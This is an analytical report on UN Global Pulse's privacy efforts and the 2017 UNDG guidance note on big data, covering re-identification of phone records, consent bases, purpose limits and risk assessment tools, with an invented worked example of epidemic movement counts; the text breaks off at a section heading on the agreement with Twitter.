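# UN Global Pulse and the 2017 UNDG Guidance Note on Big Data, Privacy and Ethics

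## Global Pulse's privacy work before the guidance note

UN Global Pulse, an innovation initiative of the UN Secretary-General, began in 2009 and promotes the use of big data in development and humanitarian work. Big data here means data that companies collect in real time in the course of business and that analysts can use to observe human behaviour, such as phone records, social media posts and card payments. In 2017 the United Nations Development Group (UNDG), a group of UN bodies that coordinates development work, approved a guidance note on how its members should handle such data. Global Pulse developed the text after several years of its own work on privacy.

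### What Global Pulse wanted from company data

Global Pulse grew out of the global economic crisis. According to an article written from within Global Pulse for the UN's magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), policymakers in 2009 did not get information about stress among vulnerable people in time to act. Companies, however, were recording behaviour as it happened. Global Pulse set up labs in New York, Jakarta and Kampala to test whether these records could fill the gap, and it urged firms to open their data for public benefit, which it called "data philanthropy".

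UN Global Pulse's *2014 Annual Report* (2015) lists 25 projects begun or finished in 2014. In an East African country, researchers compared mobile airtime purchases with a simultaneous World Food Programme household survey and found that airtime spending correlated closely with consumption of vegetables, meat and cereals. In Mexico, they used records from the operator Telefónica to study how people moved and called during floods in Tabasco. The Jakarta lab estimated daily prices of beef, chicken, onion and chili from tweets. A later project with the Spanish bank BBVA used anonymised debit card transactions to measure how long communities took to recover from a natural disaster. Most of this was pilot work. It showed that company data could track what surveys measure, but did not show that an agency had achieved better results by acting on the data.

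Demand for data rose when UN member states adopted the 2030 Agenda in September 2015. Governments and agencies now had to measure progress on its 17 Sustainable Development Goals, often in places where national surveys are infrequent. An expert group that the Secretary-General appointed in 2014 had already recommended new data sources and partnerships with companies to meet that need. Global Pulse was a member of the group and part of its secretariat.

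### Personal data and the existing UN rules

UNSCEB, the board that brings together the heads of UN organisations, later defined personal data in its *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Identifiable" is the difficult word in this definition. De-identification means altering personal data so that nobody can trace it to a person or group, and re-identification means reversing this.

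Phone records can reveal who someone is even after the phone numbers have been replaced. Each time a customer makes a call, the operator's system generates a call detail record. UN Global Pulse's *Mobile Phone Network Data for Development* (2013) explains that this record holds attributes such as the call's start time and duration, but not what the callers said. It also identifies the cell tower that carried the call, which gives the caller's approximate location. Before sharing such records, an operator usually replaces each phone number with a meaningless string of characters. Suppose the same string appears at tower 768 at 16:50 on 3 December and at tower 981 at 19:56 on 24 December. Anyone who knows that a colleague made calls near those two towers at those times may be able to work out which string is the colleague's, and so see every other call and movement in that person's record.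 Researchers who tested this on 1.5 million subscribers in a small European country found that four such points of place and time singled out 95% of them.

The UN had one general text on the subject, the General Assembly's *Guidelines for the Regulation of Computerized Personal Data Files* (1989), adopted in final form in December 1990 as resolution 45/95. Most of it sets out minimum guarantees for national laws. Whoever keeps a file must specify a legitimate purpose for it, may not use the data for incompatible purposes without the person's consent, and must let people see and correct their entries. Files should not include data likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, such as ethnic origin or religious belief. A second, much shorter part extends the guidelines to files kept by intergovernmental organisations. Each organisation should designate an authority to supervise compliance and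 may allow exceptions for files that serve humanitarian assistance.

A few agencies had their own policies, including the refugee agency UNHCR, which adopted one in 2015 for the people it assists. But these rules were designed for organisations that keep files on people they deal with. Global Pulse worked with records that a phone company had made to bill its customers, who had never heard of the project. Analysing the records for development was a new purpose, and asking millions of subscribers for consent was hardly practical.

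### The Ebola outbreak and access to phone records

The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa became the standard example of the problem. Epidemiologists wanted to know how people were moving between districts, and mobile operators held records that could have shown this. Natasha Jackson of the GSMA, the global association of mobile operators, discussed the case at a session that Global Pulse co-hosted in Brazil, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Big Data for Development* (2015). She said the operators were nervous because telecommunications law in the affected countries did not explicitly allow them to share data for such a use and imposed penalties for any breach of confidentiality.

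The GSMA drew up guidelines with data scientists and operators during the crisis, partly to reassure governments. Under the guidelines, call records stay in the operator's custody. Approved research agencies analyse them on the operator's premises and under its supervision, and only aggregated maps and statistics leave the premises. This protected customers, but it required skilled analysts in the country, and there were not always enough of them.

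Global Pulse saw this as a sign that common rules were lacking. Its director, Robert Kirkpatrick, told Mathers in a November 2014 interview for the science news site SciDev.Net that big data could not reach its potential without international standards on ethical use and privacy. At the Brazil session, Mila Romanoff, Global Pulse's privacy specialist, pointed to fragmented regulation and a lack of agreement on when an organisation must seek consent, especially in an emergency or when it reuses data for a new purpose. Jackson's account supports their view that unclear law deters companies, but it does not establish how much the records would have helped against Ebola. Access has remained conditional. GSMA's *Mobile Data for Humanitarian Action* (2026) still describes mobile network data as commercially sensitive and tightly regulated, and says its humanitarian use depends on clear governance.

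### The study with MIT

If raw records are too revealing to share, an operator can coarsen them, replacing the exact tower with a district and the exact minute with a day. Global Pulse and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how much less useful this makes the data. Noriega Campero's 2015 MIT master's thesis, *Balancing utility and privacy of high-dimensional datasets*, reported the results. He took a large set of call records, produced versions at different levels of detail, and asked ten experts how useful each would be. Four points were enough to single out more than 95% of people when locations were given by ZIP code and times by the hour, but less than 0.2% when locations were given by district and times by the week.

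The experts preferred the riskier data, but some versions exposed people more than others without being any more useful, so an operator that chose the level of detail carelessly could reduce privacy needlessly. In Brazil, Romanoff likewise concluded that smaller areas raise the risk of re-identification, but that larger ones do not always make the data less useful, because usefulness depends on the task. An agency that needs only the number of people leaving a flooded region can work with coarse data, while a researcher tracing how commuters spread dengue within a city needs individual routes.

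*Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development* (Noriega-Campero, Rutherford and colleagues, 2018) reported a larger version of the study, using a month of calls by 1.4 million people in a metropolitan region of the developing world. Combining three sizes of area, averaging from about 3 to 101 square kilometres, with time slots of 1, 6, 12 and 24 hours gave twelve datasets. Thirty-two experts in 25 institutions, working mainly on transport and urban planning, health and national statistics, scored each dataset from 1 to 10 for its usefulness in their field.

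To measure risk, the researchers defined an "information ratio". Let cᵢ be the number of data points an outsider must know to single out person i, and dᵢ the number of points the dataset holds on that person. The ratio r is the average of cᵢ/dᵢ over everyone in the dataset, and 1 − r is the average share of a person's record that the outsider then gains. In the most detailed dataset, r was 7%, or 2.6 points on average, so someone who knew 7% of a person's record could obtain the other 93%. The experts scored that dataset 9.3. In the coarsest, r was 51%, or about 32 points, and the score was 4.0. Here too, some choices were plainly poor. With daily time slots, using districts instead of whole municipalities lowered r from 51% to 29% but made the data only slightly more useful.

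Noriega-Campero and colleagues called the trade-off "stark", a more pessimistic view than Romanoff's, and concluded that coarsening alone cannot protect people. They suggested releasing the most revealing datasets only as ready-made indicators or through platforms that do not give analysts the records themselves. They would share even the coarsest datasets only with a limited number of parties bound by non-disclosure agreements. The usefulness scores call for some caution because they are the opinions of researchers who had taken part in an earlier phone data challenge in Senegal and who volunteered for the survey. Nobody measured how well an actual relief operation did with each dataset.

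### The Privacy Advisory Group

Global Pulse also sought advice from its Data Privacy Advisory Group, made up of outside experts from companies, universities, regulators and civil society who served in a personal capacity. The group could make recommendations but had no power to stop a project. The United Nations article dates the group to 2015, but Global Pulse's annual report gives 2014, and LIRNEasia's post *UN Global Pulse Data Privacy Advisory Group*, dated 25 December 2014, already names members. Members included Rohan Samarajiva, chair of LIRNEasia, an Asian policy research organisation; Alex "Sandy" Pentland of MIT, who supervised Noriega Campero's thesis; and Drudeisha Madhub, the data protection commissioner of Mauritius.

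Its members first met in person in The Hague in October 2015. On 23 October, Global Pulse and Leiden University held an expert meeting there on the responsible governance of big data. Speakers from MasterCard, Orange and the International Organization for Migration joined data protection commissioners from Berlin, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Mauritius. Leiden University's *Big Data in development and humanitarian aid*, the event announcement, listed three questions: what information organisations may use, who controls it, and what conditions they must meet before sharing it. The cases for discussion were migration data in that year's refugee crisis, phone data in the fight against Ebola, and satellite images of earthquake damage. The group also tested a draft risk assessment, an early form of the tool that Global Pulse released in 2016, on projects that used mobile, radio and social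 media data.

The members had different priorities. In a post collected in LIRNEasia's *UN Global Pulse Archives*, Samarajiva called the two days challenging and complained that Europe had raised privacy protection to "quasi-religious status". He wrote that researchers working on traffic, badly planned cities or disease in developing countries start with the social problem and deal with privacy because it is an obstacle to solving that problem. A privacy commissioner would be unlikely to put privacy second. When Romanoff spoke in Brazil three weeks later, she still presented the acceptable level of risk as an open question, and she asked the audience to consider the risk of leaving data unused as well.

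### The 2016 draft principles

Global Pulse had published privacy principles for its own work and revised them over time. The 2016 draft appears in *United Nations Global Pulse Initiative*, its overview of its privacy activities. The principles acknowledge the standards of resolution 45/95 and are not based on any particular national or regional law.

Global Pulse's central rule is that it will not access, analyse or otherwise use data containing personal information "without the knowledge or proper consent of the data subject", meaning the person the data describes. Read literally, this allows uses that people know about but have not agreed to. Romanoff put the rule more strictly in Brazil, saying that Global Pulse could not use personal information without consent. The same condition of knowledge or consent applies to the content of private communications and to any deliberate attempt to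 re-identify people in de-identified data.

Other commitments limit what Global Pulse does with data once it has access:

- It uses data only for research consistent with the UN's mandate and in support of the Sustainable Development Goals, and only the minimum necessary.
- It collects nothing from individuals for its research projects and relies on data that partners have obtained lawfully.
- It assesses risks before any substantially new project, counting harm to groups as well as to individuals, and also the expected benefits.
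- It takes stricter care with sensitive data and with children and other vulnerable people.
- It secures the data, keeps it no longer than necessary, and checks its partners' practices before working with them.

These promises covered only Global Pulse's own conduct, and the text was still marked as a draft. It provides for no supervisory authority, although under the 1990 guidelines every organisation should designate one, and it offers no remedy to people harmed by a project. Phone records without names fall outside the central rule only if they no longer count as personal information, and the work with MIT had shown that a few points of place and time are often enough to identify someone.

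### Misuse and missed use

Privacy International, a campaigning organisation based in London, pressed this point in *Big data*, a critique of big data for development. It welcomed Global Pulse's decision to adopt principles but considered them insufficient. Anonymising data, which advocates of big data say removes the need for consent, may not protect people, because a dataset that one organisation handles properly may pass to another that re-identifies the people in it. Global Pulse can make promises only about its own conduct. Combining datasets can also reveal a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, which that person never agreed to disclose. Even basic phone traffic data that Orange released in Côte d'Ivoire allowed conclusions about ethnic and political divisions.

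Privacy International also objected that people without phones or internet access do not appear in the data, so policies based on it may leave them out. It added that collecting data on the poor can enable surveillance whatever the intention, especially in countries with weak legal protection. As a remedy, it pointed to a paper by the researchers Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who proposed that people judged using big data should receive notice, a chance to challenge the result and an impartial adjudicator. The 2016 draft offers no chance to challenge the result and no impartial adjudicator.

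Kirkpatrick answered, in a slide from *Big Data Innovation for Sustainable Development and Humanitarian Action*, that "non-use of data may also cause harm". He later called this "missed use". Cheney (2019), in *For humanitarian orgs, a fine line between data misuse and missed use*, reported his view that regulators often consider only the risk to privacy and should weigh it against the harms that the data could help prevent. He wanted a public debate on where to draw the line "in very concrete cases". One such case, the World Food Programme's partnership with the data-mining company Palantir, prompted her article. Privacy activists said the partnership put recipients of food aid at risk.

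The argument is sound in principle, because people can die when a relief agency ignores good information about an epidemic. But it also needs evidence that the data would have changed the outcome, and Global Pulse offered little. The United Nations article, which treats failing to use data as at least as great a risk to the public as misusing it, concedes that there were too few compelling examples of big data at work on a large scale. Privacy International cited no instance in which anyone had re-identified people from a Global Pulse project. Its objection about the other parties in the chain is harder to answer. A benefit to the population at large does not compensate a dissident or refugee whom somebody else identifies, and a promise by Global Pulse alone could not bind the agencies and companies that handled the same data.

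## What the 2017 guidance note says and what force it has

The guidance note extended Global Pulse's approach to the agencies that run development and relief programmes. The final edition of UNDG's *Data Privacy, Ethics and Protection* opens with a statement that UNDG members approved the text by consensus and that its provisions apply to all of them. The statement lists 32 bodies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Food Programme, UNHCR, UNICEF and small offices such as that of the Secretary-General's representative for children and armed conflict.

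### Drafting and dates

Global Pulse is not one of the 32. The UNDG thanks it for developing the text, to which its Privacy Advisory Group and other outside experts contributed. In the United Nations article, Global Pulse says only that it "spearheaded efforts" on the note. Neither account shows which passages the advisers changed, so it is unclear whether Samarajiva's impatience with privacy rules or the data protection commissioners' caution influenced the note more.

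The UNDG first issued the note in a plainer edition, *Big Data for Achievement of the 2030 Agenda*, whose title has the same two halves as the later edition's but in reverse order. The UNDG lists the plainer edition under March 2017. Its bibliography cites a treaty accessed online on 30 March, so the text was almost certainly not finished before then. In July, a notice on ODBMS.org, also headed *Big Data for Achievement of the 2030 Agenda*, reported that over 30 UN agencies had approved the note, but neither edition gives the date of approval. The designed edition, *Data Privacy, Ethics and Protection* (2017), followed in November, according to its resource page.

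The designed edition adds the approval statement and has a tidier bibliography. The nine principles and the definitions are worded the same in both editions, so an agency that had started from the March text did not need to change anything in November.

Romanoff presented the note at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva that December. Saez (2017), in *Friends, Foes Of Big Data Discuss Its Promise For Development, Privacy Issues*, reported that she described it as the first UN-wide instrument on privacy, ethics and data protection for big data. The 1990 guidelines also applied across the UN, but they predated big data. Romanoff also called the note a living document that the UN could adapt as technology changed.

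### Legal status

The note's provisions "apply to all UNDG entities", but the UNDG states that the note is "not a legal document" and provides only a minimum basis for self-regulation. The UNDG recommends that each organisation write more detailed guidelines to suit its own mandate and existing rules, and consult legal, ethics, privacy and security experts "when necessary". An agency with its own data protection policy, such as UNHCR, continues to follow that policy.

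The members were willing to make little compulsory, and the word "must" occurs in only four sentences of the nine principles. Data use must be consistent with the UN Charter and further the Sustainable Development Goals. It must be compatible with, or otherwise relevant to, the purposes for which the data was obtained. Any incompatible use must have a legitimate and fair basis. Agencies must also check data for bias, but only "where practically possible". Elsewhere the principles mostly set out what agencies "should" do, or what the UNDG recommends or encourages.

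The note is even weaker on enforcement. In the introduction, the UNDG only encourages organisations to monitor their own compliance. The eighth principle is somewhat firmer, saying that they should have governance and accountability mechanisms to do so. But no agency has to report to the UNDG or any outside body, and the note specifies no consequence for a breach. The UNDG says the note is based on the 1990 guidelines, but it does not repeat their call for a supervisory authority.

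The note also does not give people a right to see their data, correct it or complain about its use. A practical reason for omitting access and correction is that an agency holding phone records without names cannot easily find one customer's entries, and looking for them would mean re-identifying that person. The UNDG could still have asked agencies to hear complaints, including from a community that believed a project had harmed it.

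The note can still influence conduct. Staff can cite it as a text their organisation has approved, and an agency can write its terms into a contract with a company. The terms then bind the agency and the company, but the people described by the data are not parties to the contract.

### Which data the note covers

The note applies to big data that companies share with UNDG members for use in their programmes. The UNDG is concerned with such data because it can affect decisions about individuals or groups. A public social media post is still personal data and can put the people it describes at risk.

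The guidance note's main scope excludes data that UN bodies collect themselves. In a footnote, the UNDG adds that many of the principles may be applied to such data too, for example to photographs and videos taken by drones. Registers of refugees or food aid recipients therefore remain mainly a matter for each agency's own policy.

An appendix suggests a use of data for each of the 17 goals. One suggestion, using spending on mobile services as a sign of income, fits the note's definition of big data well because it relies on records of how a company's customers behave. Others go beyond that definition, such as sensors that show whether a water pump works and citizens' reports on why pupils drop out of school.

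### Legitimate bases and consent

An agency should use personal data only if it can rely on at least one of four grounds, which the UNDG calls "legitimate and fair bases":

1. adequate consent of the person whose data it uses;
2. accordance with the law;
3. furtherance of the mandate of an international organisation;
4. other legitimate needs to protect the vital or best interest of a person or group.

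The third ground is the broadest in practice, because every UN agency has a mandate and can describe almost any serious project as furthering it. The second ground, "in accordance with law", is ambiguous. Under the first principle, data use should comply with applicable laws in any case, so if the phrase means only that no law forbids a use, every lawful use has a basis. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to laws that authorise a use, such as a public health statute, but the UNDG does not say which meaning it intends.

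An agency that has a basis for using data should also use it fairly, by respecting human rights, considering the interests of the people concerned, and avoiding unjustified or adverse effects on them. The UNDG recommends judging fairness with the help of the risks, harms and benefits assessment, which an agency should carry out before any new use of data. For this assessment, Section 1 refers the reader to Section 6, which is about retention, but the assessment is in Section 3. Section 3 also refers to itself for the risks of weak data security, which Section 5 covers. Both errors are in the March edition, and nobody corrected them before November. A careful reader can work out which sections were meant, but the first error is awkward because the assessment is the note's main safeguard.

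The UNDG considers consent adequate when it is "freely given, explicit, informed and in writing". Agencies should obtain consent before collecting data, and again before reusing the data for a purpose the original consent didn't cover. They should tell people about the risks as well as the benefits, and let them withdraw their consent or object. Because many people agree without understanding what they are agreeing to, the UNDG advises agencies to consider weighing harms against benefits even when they have consent.

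This standard is hard to reconcile with the UNDG's advice on companies, which says that an agency receiving data from a company should check whether the company obtained adequate consent, "directly or indirectly through the online terms of use". A customer who accepts several pages of terms without reading them may have agreed to something in writing, but has rarely given explicit and informed consent to an epidemic study by a UN agency.

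When informed consent is impossible or impractical to obtain, the UNDG still allows experts to consider using the data "as a last resort" in the vital or best interest of a person or group, for instance to save lives or reunite families. They must first carry out an additional, detailed assessment and find the use fair, lawful, legitimate and proportionate, meaning that the likely harm is not excessive in relation to the expected benefit.

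The exception and the list of four bases do not fit together well. The phrase "as a last resort" implies that consent is normally required, but in the list consent is one of four alternatives, any of which is enough. An agency that relies on its mandate may conclude that it never needed consent, in which case it has no reason to use the exception or carry out the additional assessment. A more cautious agency may ask for consent first and treat everything else as exceptional. The wording supports both readings, although the list is in the principles themselves and the exception is only in the definitions at the back.

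UN Global Pulse's 2016 draft was stricter. It required people's knowledge or consent, with no exception for emergencies or for Global Pulse's own mandate. It also excluded data that people had shared with a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the 2017 note does not mention. Under the note, an agency may use records that identify people without getting their consent or telling them. It may also re-identify people in de-identified data if it has any of the four bases.

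There is a reasonable case for relaxing the rule. Global Pulse did research and could often work without names, but an agency looking for a lost child's parents needs names and cannot ask the parents for permission before finding them. The UN General Assembly allowed humanitarian exceptions in 1990, but only if an organisation specifically provided for them. The mandate basis is general, so it covers a study of household spending as well as a search for missing relatives.

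### Purpose specification

The note's second principle deals with changes of purpose, because a company that shares its records has already collected them for its own reasons. The agency should first define what it wants the data for, as narrowly and precisely as is practical, and tailor its request to that purpose. It should do this no later than when it gains access. "Improving public health" would be too vague, while "estimating weekly travel between districts during the present outbreak" would probably be narrow enough.

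The agency then compares its purpose with the one for which the data was obtained. A new purpose is not incompatible merely because it is different. The UNDG gives three examples of criteria that an agency "could" consider:

- how the change may affect individuals or groups;
- what type of data is involved, for example whether it is public or sensitive;
- what the agency or company has done to hide people's identity, for example by encryption or by replacing names with codes.

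The examples do not include how closely the two purposes are related or what customers expected when they gave the company their data. An agency may consider these points, but the note does not prompt it to.

Even if the purposes are incompatible, the agency may proceed, provided it has a legitimate and fair basis. The UN General Assembly's 1990 guidelines required the person's consent for this. Under those guidelines, the keeper of a file was also expected to publicise its purpose, or bring it to the person's attention, when establishing the file. The 2017 note covers publicity separately, under its eighth principle, and allows exceptions.

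The compatibility test therefore has little effect. An agency needs one of the four bases to use personal data at all, to change the purpose, and to use the data for an incompatible purpose. If its mandate meets the first requirement, it will normally meet the other two.

### Billing records in an epidemic

The appendix suggests using phone users' movements to predict the spread of infectious diseases. Suppose a health agency asks a mobile operator for call records during an outbreak and states its purpose in advance, in the narrow form given above. The operator collected those records to bill its customers.

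The word "obtained" is ambiguous. If it refers to the agency receiving the records from the operator, the purposes match automatically, because the agency obtained the records to study the outbreak. The test is useful only if "obtained" refers to the operator's original collection of the records, but the UNDG does not specify whose purpose counts.

On the second reading, the agency considers the criteria. A count of travellers between two districts does not directly affect any one traveller, but a government might close a road because of it, which would hurt traders and patients on the far side. The UNDG's list of sensitive data does not include location, but it ends with data on any person or group facing a risk of harm, which in an epidemic could mean nearly everyone. The operator has replaced the phone numbers with meaningless codes, which counts in the agency's favour. But by the UNDG's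 definition, this method still allows one person to be distinguished from another, so the risk of re-identification remains. The UNDG warns in its definitions that de-identified data may need the same protection as openly personal data, but it sets no level of protection that would make a new purpose compatible.

Two conscientious officials could therefore disagree about the same records without either breaching the note. The disagreement might not matter much, since an agency that found the purposes incompatible could still rely on its health mandate or on the vital interests of the population. The main obstacles would be an unfavourable risk assessment, the agency's own policy or national law. Had the note existed during the Ebola outbreak, it would have given the agencies a common position in talks with the operators, but it could not have given the operators the legal permission they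 lacked.

If the outbreak ends and another department wants the same records to study irregular migration, that is a new purpose, so the agency should define it and reassess the risks. The possible effects are more serious because a government could act against the people whose routes appear in the results. A cautious agency would refuse, but one with a mandate on migration could find a basis for going ahead.

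Some of this flexibility was probably unavoidable. The 32 bodies have very different tasks and could hardly have agreed on a fixed list of permitted uses. A strict consent rule would also prevent most work with phone records in an emergency. But the organisation that wants the data also decides whether its reasons are good enough.

### Security and retention

The security rules are more concrete. The UNDG wants agencies to encrypt personal and sensitive data whenever they send it to or from a networked server, to limit access to staff who need it, and to train those staff regularly. Where appropriate, agencies should consider working with data that the company supplying it has already de-identified. The people who de-identify a dataset should not also analyse it, since they know best how to reverse the process. Agencies should consider storing sensitive data outside the cloud.

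The UNDG also recommends "Privacy by Design", Ann Cavoukian's approach of building privacy into a system from the start. Agencies should have procedures for reporting breaches, but the note does not specify whom they should notify. Agencies may consider cost when choosing safeguards, which should not disproportionately reduce the usefulness of the data. Global Pulse had studied this trade-off between protecting data and keeping it useful with MIT. The UNDG gives no figure for an acceptable risk.

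An agency should use no more data, and no more detail, than its purpose requires. In the epidemic example, that would favour weekly totals by district over individual routes. It should not keep datasets just in case they prove useful, and it should delete data permanently once the purpose is fulfilled, unless it has a legitimate and fair basis for keeping it longer. In a footnote to the March edition, the UNDG says the retention guidance applies primarily to datasets its members hold. If researchers analyse call records on the operator's premises, as under the GSMA's Ebola guidelines, the operator keeps the records, so the retention guidance mostly does not apply.

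### Data quality and automated decisions

Under the guidance note, agencies should check, as far as reasonably possible, that data is accurate, complete and up to date. They should also look for bias, which partly answers Privacy International's objection that people without phones do not appear in phone data. This duty does not cover what an agency should do when it finds such a gap, or whether a dataset can be too skewed to use.

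The UNDG also advises against leaving data analysis to algorithms, without human intervention and expert knowledge of the subject, when the resulting decision is likely to have "any impact" on people, which is a low threshold. Its stated reason is that poor data can cause harm, so the human is there mainly to catch errors. Saez reported that Sophie Kwasny of the Council of Europe described a different approach at the Geneva forum, from the draft revision of the Council's data protection convention. People would have a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests solely on automatic processing, without consideration of their views. The draft covers fewer decisions than the UNDG's advice to agencies, but it would give the people affected a right they could invoke.

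### Openness

At a minimum, an agency should publicly disclose the existence, nature and purpose of its data use, how long it expects to keep the data, and the algorithms it applies, in language a general audience can understand. This is the closest the note comes to the "knowledge" that Global Pulse required in 2016, although a notice on an agency's website is unlikely to reach most of the phone customers concerned. The UNDG also lets an agency withhold the information for any "legitimate reason", a term it does not define.

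Under the guidance note, an agency should make its data open whenever possible, unless the risks outweigh the benefits or the agency has another legitimate reason to keep it closed. Publishing data can expose people whom the analysis did not, because anyone can then combine it with other sources. The UNDG therefore recommends a separate assessment before release, even if the agency has already assessed the project.

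## Risk assessment and due diligence in practice

Under the guidance note's third principle, an agency should carry out a risks, harms and benefits assessment before starting a new use of data or substantially changing an existing one. The UNDG leaves most of the method to the agency, but Global Pulse has published a more detailed questionnaire that agencies can use.

### What an assessment should cover

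The UNDG recommends a diverse team that includes experts in law, ethics, security and the subject of the project. Where "reasonably practical", the team should include a representative of the people the project could affect. It should consider physical, emotional and economic harm, harm from violations of people's rights, and the social, geographic, political and religious setting. It should also consider digital literacy, meaning how well the users of the data and the people it describes understand the possible consequences of sharing it.

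The assessment covers harm to groups as well as individuals, including groups that have no legal recognition or are unknown when the project starts. Removing names does not prevent harm to a group. UN Global Pulse's *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment Tool*, the first part of the questionnaire, gives the example of a project that inadvertently reveals that a group of protesters came from a particular village. Nobody can identify the individual protesters, but the authorities could retaliate against the whole village.

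For each harm, the team should consider its likelihood, magnitude and severity. The Guidance Note does not explain how magnitude differs from severity and gives no scale for any of the three. The harm should be proportionate to the benefits, but the note sets no threshold and does not require anyone outside the agency to review the assessment.

The third principle also sets a stricter standard, that people "should not be exposed to harm" as a result of data use. Taken literally, this rules out a project that might expose one village to reprisals, however many people it helps elsewhere, though the same project could go ahead under the proportionality test. The UNDG does not say which standard prevails, and an agency that wants to proceed will probably rely on proportionality.

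The fourth principle calls for stricter protection of sensitive data, including data on children and vulnerable people, without specifying the extra measures. Its more useful point is that context can make ordinary data sensitive. A building's location is harmless in most places, but in a war it can show an armed group where refugees live. An agency therefore cannot classify a dataset once and rely on that label in every country. Where possible, it should consult the groups concerned before deciding how to use sensitive data.

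### Checks on partners

The ninth principle covers the companies and other outside organisations that an agency works with. They should obey the law, act consistently with the UN's mandate and rules, and follow the guidance note, which includes having a legitimate and fair basis for sharing data. The UNDG recommends that agencies carry out due diligence on the data practices of any potential partner and sign a legally binding agreement on matters such as security, storage, retention, reuse and the merging of datasets.

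The UNDG says these agreements are meant to ensure "reliable and secure access" to the partner's data. This mainly serves the agency, although limits on retention and reuse would also protect the people the data describes. The note does not specify what evidence an agency should ask for, or what it should do if a partner refuses to answer. UN Global Pulse (2016) went further in its own principles, promising to "ensure" that its partners complied with data protection law and standards.

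Global Pulse's questionnaire has separate questions for companies that supply data and organisations that receive it from the agency, such as cloud hosts and analytics firms. The agency asks whether a supplier has a legitimate basis for providing the data for the particular project, and whether a recipient's standards are at least as strict as those in the questionnaire. The agency should transfer personal data only to a partner that will protect it appropriately, a condition also found in the 2018 UN principles. Security certificates can serve as evidence. The agency should also find out where a cloud host will keep the data, because the location affects which laws apply.

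### The Level 1 checklist

According to the *Global Pulse Annual Report 2016*, the first version of the assessment tool, from 2016, had seven checkpoints, and UN Global Pulse refined it over several months of testing with UN agencies. The guidance note's definitions draw on the tool's advice about re-identification, but its third principle does not mention the tool, so agencies are free to use another.

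Global Pulse updated the checklist in 2019, and it is now Level 1 of a two-level assessment. The Level 2 form dates from 2020.

The 2019 checklist has 19 questions about the type of data, how the agency will obtain and use it, what it will tell the public, who will receive the data, and what harm could follow. Nearly all of them offer the answers "Yes", "No", "Don't know" and "Not applicable". A team that answers "Not applicable" has to explain why. "Don't know" counts as a risk, and the team should consult an expert and then change the answer. It should not make a final decision while any "Don't know" remains. This rule stops a team from treating a lack of information as a lack of risk, but it depends on honest answers because the team itself decides what it knows.

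At the end, the team chooses one of four outcomes:

- cancel the project, because the harms outweigh the benefits and nothing can reduce the risks;
- reduce the risks and go ahead;
- go ahead, because harm is unlikely and would not be severe, and the benefits are greater;
- ask experts for more guidance.

None of these fits a project that could do serious harm but has even greater benefits, as a search for missing relatives in a war zone might. The scoring instructions list which answers indicate a risk, but they omit the question on whether the agency will tell anyone about its use of the data. A "No" to that question is therefore not marked as a risk, although teams are told earlier to think about the possible harm behind every "No".

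The person leading the assessment signs it, as do the colleagues and experts who helped. The checklist does not require an outside signature.

### What Level 2 adds

Global Pulse gives three different thresholds for a Level 2 assessment. The checklist calls for Level 2 if risks or harms are high or unclear. *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment, Level 2* applies when they are "medium or high". The tool's web page, *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment Tool* (2016), mentions only high risks. None of the three defines "medium" or "high", so a team with a moderately risky project can find support for stopping at Level 1.

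Level 2 calls for a team of at least four people with different backgrounds, such as a project manager, a data scientist, a lawyer or privacy specialist, and a security specialist. The team should consider adding a member from outside the institution where this is "reasonably possible and beneficial". It should keep a record of its discussions, including disagreements and the reasons for any changes, at least until the project ends and the agency deletes the data.

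Level 2 also provides the rating scales that the guidance note lacks. The team estimates likelihood as a percentage and magnitude as the number of people affected or, for economic harm, the size of the loss. It rates severity from 1 to 7, based on what the harm would mean to the people who suffer it. It rates expected benefits the same way. The team then estimates the likelihood of eight common risks, including leaks, misuse, re-identification, breaches of law and poor data. If it has no basis for an estimate, it should treat the risk as high.

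In the last part, the team compares the benefits of using the data with the risks of using it and of not using it. This brings Kirkpatrick's argument about "missed use" into the decision, but it also makes double counting easy. If a project could save a hundred lives, saving them is the benefit of using the data, and losing them is the risk of not using it. A team that enters the lives in both columns overstates the case for going ahead. The form has no formula for combining the figures and no rule for settling disagreements. Each member records a decision and the reasons for it.

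### An illustration: movement counts in an epidemic

Suppose a phone operator offers a health agency counts of its customers' journeys during an epidemic. The figures here are invented. The operator divides the country into 600 small areas and counts the journeys from each area to every other area in each hour, which makes 600 × 599 × 24, or about 8.6 million counts a day. If customers make 2 million such journeys a day, the average count is about 0.23. Most counts are zero, and many of the others describe one person. Someone who knows that a neighbour left the village at five in the morning could find out from the counts where she went.

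The agency works through the checklist before accepting the offer. These answers change the project:

| Question | First answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Could the data single out a person? | Yes | The operator supplies daily counts for 40 districts and withholds any count below 15. |
| Does the operator have a legitimate basis for sharing? | Don't know | A lawyer checks the customer terms and the operator's licence, and the decision waits. |
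| Does the use comply with the law? | No | The agency obtains the telecommunications regulator's permission first. |
| Is the data accurate and relevant? | No | Few people in two mountain districts own phones, so the agency adds a survey there. |
| Do the agency's partners meet the same standards? | No | A university team agrees to delete the data after 30 days and not to reuse it. |
| Would publication create disproportionate risks? | Yes | The agency publishes national trends only. |

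With 40 districts there are only 1,560 counts a day. If 300,000 journeys cross a district boundary each day, the average count is about 192. The operator also has to withhold some totals, because they can reveal a missing count. If it reports that 412 people left a district and the counts it supplies add up to 405, the one missing count must be 7.

These changes protect individuals better than groups. Suppose one district is home to 4,000 members of a minority whom others already blame for the disease. A count of 60 travellers a day from that district to the capital is well above the minimum of 15 and identifies nobody, but officials could use it to justify closing the district. The agency might combine the district with a neighbouring one and ask a representative of the minority to join the team. If the team still considers the risk moderate, it should go on to Level 2 according to the Level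 2 form, but not according to the web page.

At Level 2, the team estimates a 30% chance of helping 500,000 people, with a significance of 6, and a 5% chance of harming the 4,000, with a severity of 6. Multiplying the three figures gives 900,000 for the benefit and 1,200 for the harm. Even if the harm were certain, its score would be only 24,000. Under this method, harm to a small minority would rarely outweigh the benefit to a large population. Global Pulse does not ask teams to multiply the figures, and it advises that the risk of some severe harms should be extremely low, so the team's written reasons matter more than its scores.

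### The agreement with Twitter

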